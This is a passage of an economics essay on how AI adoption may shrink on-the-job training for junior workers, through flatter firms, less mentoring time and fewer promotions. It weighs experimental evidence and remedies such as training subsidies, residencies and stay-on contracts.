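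When learning on the job is important enough, this economy can settle into either of two states. In the high-learning state, cheaper AI helps managers create more work for juniors, who learn faster and become better managers. In the low-learning state, cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Firms' profits are about the same in both states, so workers bear almost all of the loss from low learning, and firms have little reason to push for the high-learning state. Workers' wages are higher in the low-learning state, so good starting salaries would not be a sign that an economy is in the better state. The model cannot show which state a real economy is in.

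### Managers with less time to teach

Flattening can weaken training even in a firm that hires as many juniors as before, because managers and experienced colleagues do much of the teaching. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large US company that closed offices and later ordered staff to return. Younger engineers got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Other employers also became more likely to hire them away, a risk that discourages firms from providing general training.

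A manager whose team grows has less time to coach each person, an effect that Ide calls attention dilution. Conversely, an expert left with fewer novices after automation may teach each of them better. Larger teams do have one advantage for learning, because they let more people work for the best managers. Gallup's advice to give talented managers larger teams relies on this, but it helps juniors only if those managers still have time for them.

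Flatter firms also have fewer posts to promote people into. Suppose a team leader's job falls vacant every four years and always goes to a member of the team. Each member has about a 3% chance of promotion in any year in a team of eight, and about 1.6% in a team of 16. Ewens and Giroud connect the lower promotion rates and shorter stays at flatter firms to theories in which the prospect of promotion motivates people.

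Shorter stays make Becker's problem worse, because the firm has less time to recover what it spent on training. A firm that removes layers could train less and hire more experienced people from outside, but this works only while other firms still train them. Causation may also run the other way, since firms that prefer to hire experienced people need fewer steps on their own job ladder.

### What people learn when they work with AI

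Experiments on learning with AI are few, and their results are mixed. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which participants randomly assigned to use AI developed less skill.

The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is more encouraging. Novices among the 5,179 support agents became 34% more productive with a chatbot that suggested answers, according to Garicano's slides. Garicano also told Epoch AI that the novices seemed to learn faster and, when the chatbot was switched off, to keep some of what they had learned.

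These results can both be right. The chatbot passed on the methods of the best human agents, but novices still had to talk to customers themselves. Similar questions also came up often, so novices had many chances to memorise good answers. A junior lawyer who gets a finished contract review from an AI sees which clauses are risky, but does not practise finding them. People may therefore learn more when AI advises them than when it does the task for them. If so, the move from assistants to agents would harm training. Neither experiment can show whether participants go on to become experts.

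### Tutors, faster promotion and harder first jobs

Ide suggests that AI could make expertise easier to acquire by giving novices a wide range of examples and guidance on demand. A good AI tutor would help juniors, but it would not necessarily make firms more willing to hire them. In the simple version of Garicano and Rayo's model, if a tutor has brought a graduate to 60% of full output, the graduate can leave and earn that much elsewhere. The firm can therefore train the graduate for only 5.1 years, and its profit is 3.1 years of an expert's output instead of 3.7.

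Shorter training could also be good for juniors. Firms in the model prolong it to keep juniors from leaving, so at a ratio of 2 a junior becomes an expert three years sooner and still gets hired. But the model assumes firms can pass on knowledge as quickly as they like. If good judgement takes years of practice, a firm with only four profitable years will produce only partly trained people. Promotions rose only slightly at the AI-adopting firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, far too little to make up for the fall in junior hiring.

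Juniors might instead start on harder work. These jobs would pay better, but Autor and Thompson point out that such jobs shut out less expert workers, who here include the people who would have learned on the simple tasks. New technology can also create junior work. Ide gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over clerks' arithmetic but created work for junior analysts, who standardised data and audited complex formulas. So far, Hosseini and Lichtinger have found no sign in job adverts that tasks are moving from seniors to juniors.

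Garicano suggests that firms might hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI output. But Silicon Continent describes a *supervision threshold*, below which people know too little to notice the AI's mistakes, and graduates who direct agents from their first day could easily be below it. Garicano has his first-year students do their problem sets by hand and requires his second-year students to use AI. A firm could similarly help juniors reach the threshold by having them do a task unaided before they see the AI's version, though it would be paying for work it did not need.

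A more radical objection is that AI may soon take over experts' work too, which would make the lost training matter less. Ide replies that people would still have to judge when AI output is reliable. But even the possibility that experts won't be needed discourages training today, because a firm that plans to recover its training costs over ten years has to guess how much it will need experts by then. Coding agents are improving quickly, so a software firm has good reason to expect to need experts less.

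### Remedies

One option in Kellogg Insight's article is a contract in which trainees agree to stay with the firm at lower pay for an extended period after their training. If courts enforced such contracts, the firm could teach trainees quickly without fear of losing them, but trainees would be stuck with one employer for years. Football has a different solution, in which a club that signs a trained player pays a transfer fee to the player's old club. Garicano could think of no other field where this happens.

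Governments could subsidise the training instead. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the earlier example with a ratio of 1.5, a firm lost 0.3 years of an expert's output on each junior. If an expert produces $200,000 a year, a subsidy of $60,000 would cover the loss. But firms that would have trained juniors anyway would also claim it. If 80 of every 100 subsidised posts would have existed without the scheme, the government pays for five posts, or $300,000, for each one it adds. Tacit knowledge is also hard to verify, so an inspector can check that a junior attended the training but not how much a senior colleague taught them.

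Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a general tax on AI, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work. They propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising spending on new tasks at the same rate. A tax office would struggle to tell the two uses apart when a firm uses the same software for both. Ide suggests more targeted measures, including subsidies for junior posts that give access to good mentors and training modelled on medical residencies.

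A medical residency is close to the traditional bargain, in which juniors exchange work for training. New doctors work long hours for modest pay under senior supervision, and hospitals need their work. Licensing rules also make the residency hard to skip. A residency in law or accounting would lack some of these advantages. If AI can do the residents' routine work, somebody else has to pay for their time, and most office jobs have no licence to make the training compulsory. Limits on hours or on the length of training would protect residents from exploitation, but also reduce the work they can offer in return for training.

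Rayo favours better preparation at university, so that graduates start work above the AI's level. Firms would then not have to teach new hires for free at first. However, that level rises whenever AI improves, so each class of graduates would have to know more than the last. Universities also teach mostly codified knowledge, and Garicano points out that law schools would already teach the rest if anyone could write it down.

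The case for all these remedies rests on theory rather than trials. A government could test a subsidy by offering it to a random half of the firms that apply. Researchers could then compare how many juniors the two groups hired, how well those juniors did difficult tasks without AI, and how many left for competitors. They would know the number of hires within a year, but would need perhaps five years to learn whether the juniors had become experts. By then, the AI the juniors were training to supervise would have changed several times.
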